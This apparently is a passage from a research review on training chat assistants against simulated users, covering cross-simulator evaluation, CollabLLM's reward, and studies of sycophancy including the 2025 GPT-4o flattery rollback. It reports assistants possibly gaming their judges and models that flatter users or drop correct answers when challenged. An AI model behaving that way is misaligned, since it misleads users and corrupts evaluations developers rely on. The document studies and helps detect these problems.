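In cross-simulator evaluation, a developer trains an assistant with one simulated user and tests it with others. If the assistant has only learned to exploit the simulated user it trained with, its advantage should shrink with the others. The table shows the judges' scores out of 100. The final row uses another fine-tuned simulated user, which was built from a separate set of WildChat conversations and never used to train the assistants.

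| Tested with | Untrained | Trained with prompted | Trained with real opening | Trained with varied styles | Trained with fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Prompted, real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Prompted, real opening, varied styles | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Separate fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

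Only scores in the same row are comparable, because some simulated users are easier to please. With the prompted user, the two assistants that people later compared score almost the same, 88.5 and 88.7. With the separate fine-tuned user, they score 73.0 and 82.8, and people also preferred the higher-scoring one. A developer who ran only the first test would have no reason to choose one over the other.

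This check is much cheaper than a human study, but it doesn't replace one. When tested with the separate fine-tuned user, the assistant trained with the prompted user still scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, yet people showed no clear preference for it. The same two judges supplied the training reward and every score in the table, so the assistant may have learned to score well with those judges in particular. Its small gain on WildBench, which used other judges, fits this explanation. Another possibility is that the assistant improved on requests other than writing. A developer can test the first explanation by changing the judge as well as the simulated user.

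Suh and colleagues also compared how two assistants performed as conversations got longer. The first was trained with the fine-tuned user and the second with the prompted user that had real openings. When the fine-tuned user tested them, both scored lower in longer conversations, but the second assistant's scores fell faster. When the prompted user tested them, the gap hardly changed. The researchers explain that the second assistant had never practised on difficult follow-up messages, so its errors accumulated. However, the simulated user decides when to stop, so the longer conversations may also have been harder from the start. People's preference for the first assistant also tended to grow over the turns, but the intervals for single turns were wide.

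### Larger simulated users, or none

Using a larger model to play the user helped only when the researchers fine-tuned it. Without fine-tuning, using a prompt and varied styles, assistants trained with Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B beat the untrained assistant in 60.0% and 63.3% of WildBench comparisons. Neither rate differed significantly from the original model's 61.3%. With fine-tuned user models, the assistant's win rate was 67.9% when the user model had 7 billion parameters, 68.4% at 14 billion and 75.0% at 32 billion. Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger prompted model writes more fluently without becoming more like a real user.

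The researchers also trained an assistant without any simulated user. It wrote only the next reply in a real conversation and was rewarded for that reply. On WildBench, it won 67.9% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 49.3% with the one trained against the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned user, which is a tie. This method has an advantage on WildBench because the benchmark also scores single replies to recorded conversations. In live simulations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than the one trained without a simulated user. The human study didn't include the latter. A developer with enough real conversations to fine-tune a simulated user should therefore try training the assistant directly on them, to see whether simulation adds anything.

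The main limitation of these results is that the assistants were small. A much stronger assistant might gain less from practice with vague requests, or might be better at finding faults in the simulated user. The researchers repeated the WildBench comparison with an even smaller assistant, of 1.5 billion parameters, and the four simulated users came out in the same order. They trained each combination of assistant and simulated user only once, so the intervals don't account for variation between training runs. All the conversations were in English.

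Even a fine-tuned simulated user can become less realistic over time, because it is trained on how people answered older assistants, and the new assistant may come to behave quite differently during training. Suh and colleagues suggest either starting simulations partway through real conversations and running them for only a few turns, or periodically collecting new human conversations and retraining the simulated user on them.

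### Why CollabLLM had better results with people

An earlier experiment trained an assistant with a prompted user and did report gains with real people. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, wanted assistants to ask useful questions instead of guessing, so they rewarded each reply for what happened afterwards. For each candidate reply, their program simulated up to two further turns, did this three times, and averaged the rewards of the resulting conversations:

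Reward = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The reward is task success minus a length penalty, plus interactivity. Task success compares the final result with a reference, such as the correct answer to a maths problem or an existing article that the simulated user is trying to recreate. The length penalty grows with the number of tokens the user reads and writes, up to a maximum of 1. For maths, the penalty per token (λ) was 0.0005. A judge scores interactivity, meaning how well the assistant engages with the user, from 0 to 1. With an interactivity of 0.8, a correct answer after 1,300 tokens gets 1 − 0.65 + 0.8, or 1.15, while a wrong answer after 3,000 tokens gets 0 − 1 + 0.8, or −0.2.

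When a reply is scored on the simulated conversation that follows it, a clarifying question can be credited for the answer it leads to. In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code based on wrong guesses about what the user wants, and the other asks for details. A judge that scored only the helpfulness of the replies preferred the code, but the question scored higher when the simulated conversations were used.

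In simulation, training with this reward doubled the interactivity score for document writing, from 0.46 to 0.92, but similarity to the target article rose by only about 14%, from 32.2 to 36.8 out of 100. The judge's part of the reward may therefore be easier to raise than the part calculated from a reference.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents, each with one of three assistants: the original Llama 3.1 8B, the same model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM. CollabLLM's users spent 10.4% less time than users of the original model. They praised its questions, although some complained that it asked for information they had already given.

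The CollabLLM paper reports a 17.6% increase in satisfaction. This is probably a difference in percentage points, not a rise in the average rating, because 56.9% of CollabLLM's users rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of the original model's users, a gap of exactly 17.6 points. The published percentages fit groups of 58 and 61 people. With groups that small, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to 35 points, so an improvement is plausible but its size is uncertain.

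| | CollabLLM | Prompted user in the study by Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Reward | Task success, brevity, interactivity | Helpfulness |
| Training tasks | Documents, code, maths | Varied requests from WildChat |
| Human test | Each person rates one assistant | Each person chooses between two replies every turn |
| Result | 56.9% against 39.3% rate the document 9 or 10 | 50.6% win rate |

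The reward is a more likely explanation for the difference than the simulated user's prompt, which Suh and colleagues adapted from CollabLLM. An overly agreeable simulated user can make a poor conversation look successful to a judge, but it can't make a wrong answer match the reference. The rubric that Suh and colleagues used as their whole reward was one of the alternatives tested in CollabLLM. When Wu and colleagues applied it to single replies, the resulting assistant was worse than the one trained with their full reward.

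The design of the human tests may also matter. Side-by-side choices can put an assistant that asks questions at a disadvantage, whereas someone who talks to only one assistant answers its question and sees the result. CollabLLM's participants were also told to share their notes gradually and answer the assistant's questions, which made them behave more like the simulated user. Suh and colleagues followed the same general protocol, so these instructions may not explain the difference, but they could make asking questions look more useful than it would be with people who explain everything at once.

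The assistants and training tasks differed too. To find out which difference mattered, a researcher would have to train the same assistant with each combination of the two rewards and two kinds of simulated user, then test all four versions the same way with people.

### When people are satisfied but not helped

Training with more realistic simulated users can bring an assistant's replies closer to what people like, but people sometimes like replies that don't help them. OpenAI had this problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

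OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a GPT-4o update came to flatter users. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went with the positive results. In its first statement, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. This account is the company's own early assessment, and it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

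A useful signal can have this effect if it gets too much weight. Suppose a frank reply scores 8 on the main reward and 6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user ratings get 30% of the weight, the frank reply wins 7.4 to 6.9. If they get 50%, the flattering one wins 7.5 to 7.0. The flattering reply wins at any weight above 40%.

Experiments confirm that people can prefer replies that leave them worse judges of their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 2,405 people in the United States for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one experiment, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel from their own lives with an assistant that either tended to endorse their actions or didn't. Those with the endorsing assistant rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half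 a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the assistant more and were more inclined to use it again. They also rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, according to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

Some of these people may have been right about their quarrels. In the other experiments, participants imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and the effects were larger. The experiments measured what people intended to do immediately afterwards, not what they did.

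The effects may also build up. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes five studies, one of which lasted three weeks. By the end of that study, people who used a flattering assistant were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions. When people could choose between styles, most preferred the flattering one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

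More flattery doesn't always raise satisfaction. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy first, one to be gently agreeable, and one to agree even when the user was wrong, while the fourth had no special instructions. In separate tests, a simulated challenger repeatedly pushed each version towards a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the one with no special instructions 59.6%, and the most agreeable one 8.7%.

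In two studies, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of these four versions and 198 used one for feedback on emails. Participants rated the accuracy-first version less satisfying and less respectful than the other three. The two agreeable versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions. With about 50 people per version in each study, the studies could have missed small differences.

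These results fit those of the quarrel experiment better than they first appear to. In that experiment, the endorsing assistant approved of users' actions about as often as ordinary commercial models do, so the experiment compared a normal amount of agreement with a smaller amount. In both cases, people rated an assistant lower for disagreeing with them. Training an assistant only on satisfaction may therefore make it disagree less often when disagreement would be useful, even if extra compliments don't raise its scores.

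A perfectly faithful simulated user would reproduce this error. It would rate the endorsing assistant higher after a quarrel, just as people did, and training on those ratings would make the assistant more agreeable. Comparing the simulated ratings with human ones wouldn't reveal the problem, because the two would match. Cross-simulator evaluation would also miss it if all the simulated users shared people's preference. To detect it, the developer has to measure something other than satisfaction, such as whether the assistant keeps a correct answer when the user objects.

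### Whether simulated users reward flattery more than people do

The closest evidence comes from language models used as judges. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy, and had a model write a plain and a flattering version of each answer. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for human annotators. If that difference still holds for current models, training on a judge's score would encourage flattery more than training on these annotators' choices.

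The annotators were reading flattery addressed to someone else, though, and might have liked it more if the opinions had been their own. The study also tested reward models, which developers train on human preferences to score replies. These scored flattering replies higher about as often as the annotators preferred them. But *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that datasets of human preferences used in training reward replies that protect the user's self-image.

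A simulated user might react to flattery differently from a judge. The model playing the user may have learned to approve of flattering replies from preferences that favored them. But a simulated user that thanks the assistant for almost everything can't reward flattery much more than other replies, and one with a strict list of requirements may ignore it.

Before training, a developer can measure whether simulated users reward flattery more than people do. Both groups rate ordinary replies and versions that add flattery but keep the same content. If flattery raises people's average rating from 7.0 to 7.2 and simulated users' from 8.4 to 9.0, the simulated users reward it three times as strongly. The same test should include replies that are correct but unwelcome, such as telling the nurse that she can't afford two weeks in Manhattan. If simulated users lower their ratings for such replies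 more than people do, training on their ratings will discourage honest disagreement more than training on people's ratings would.
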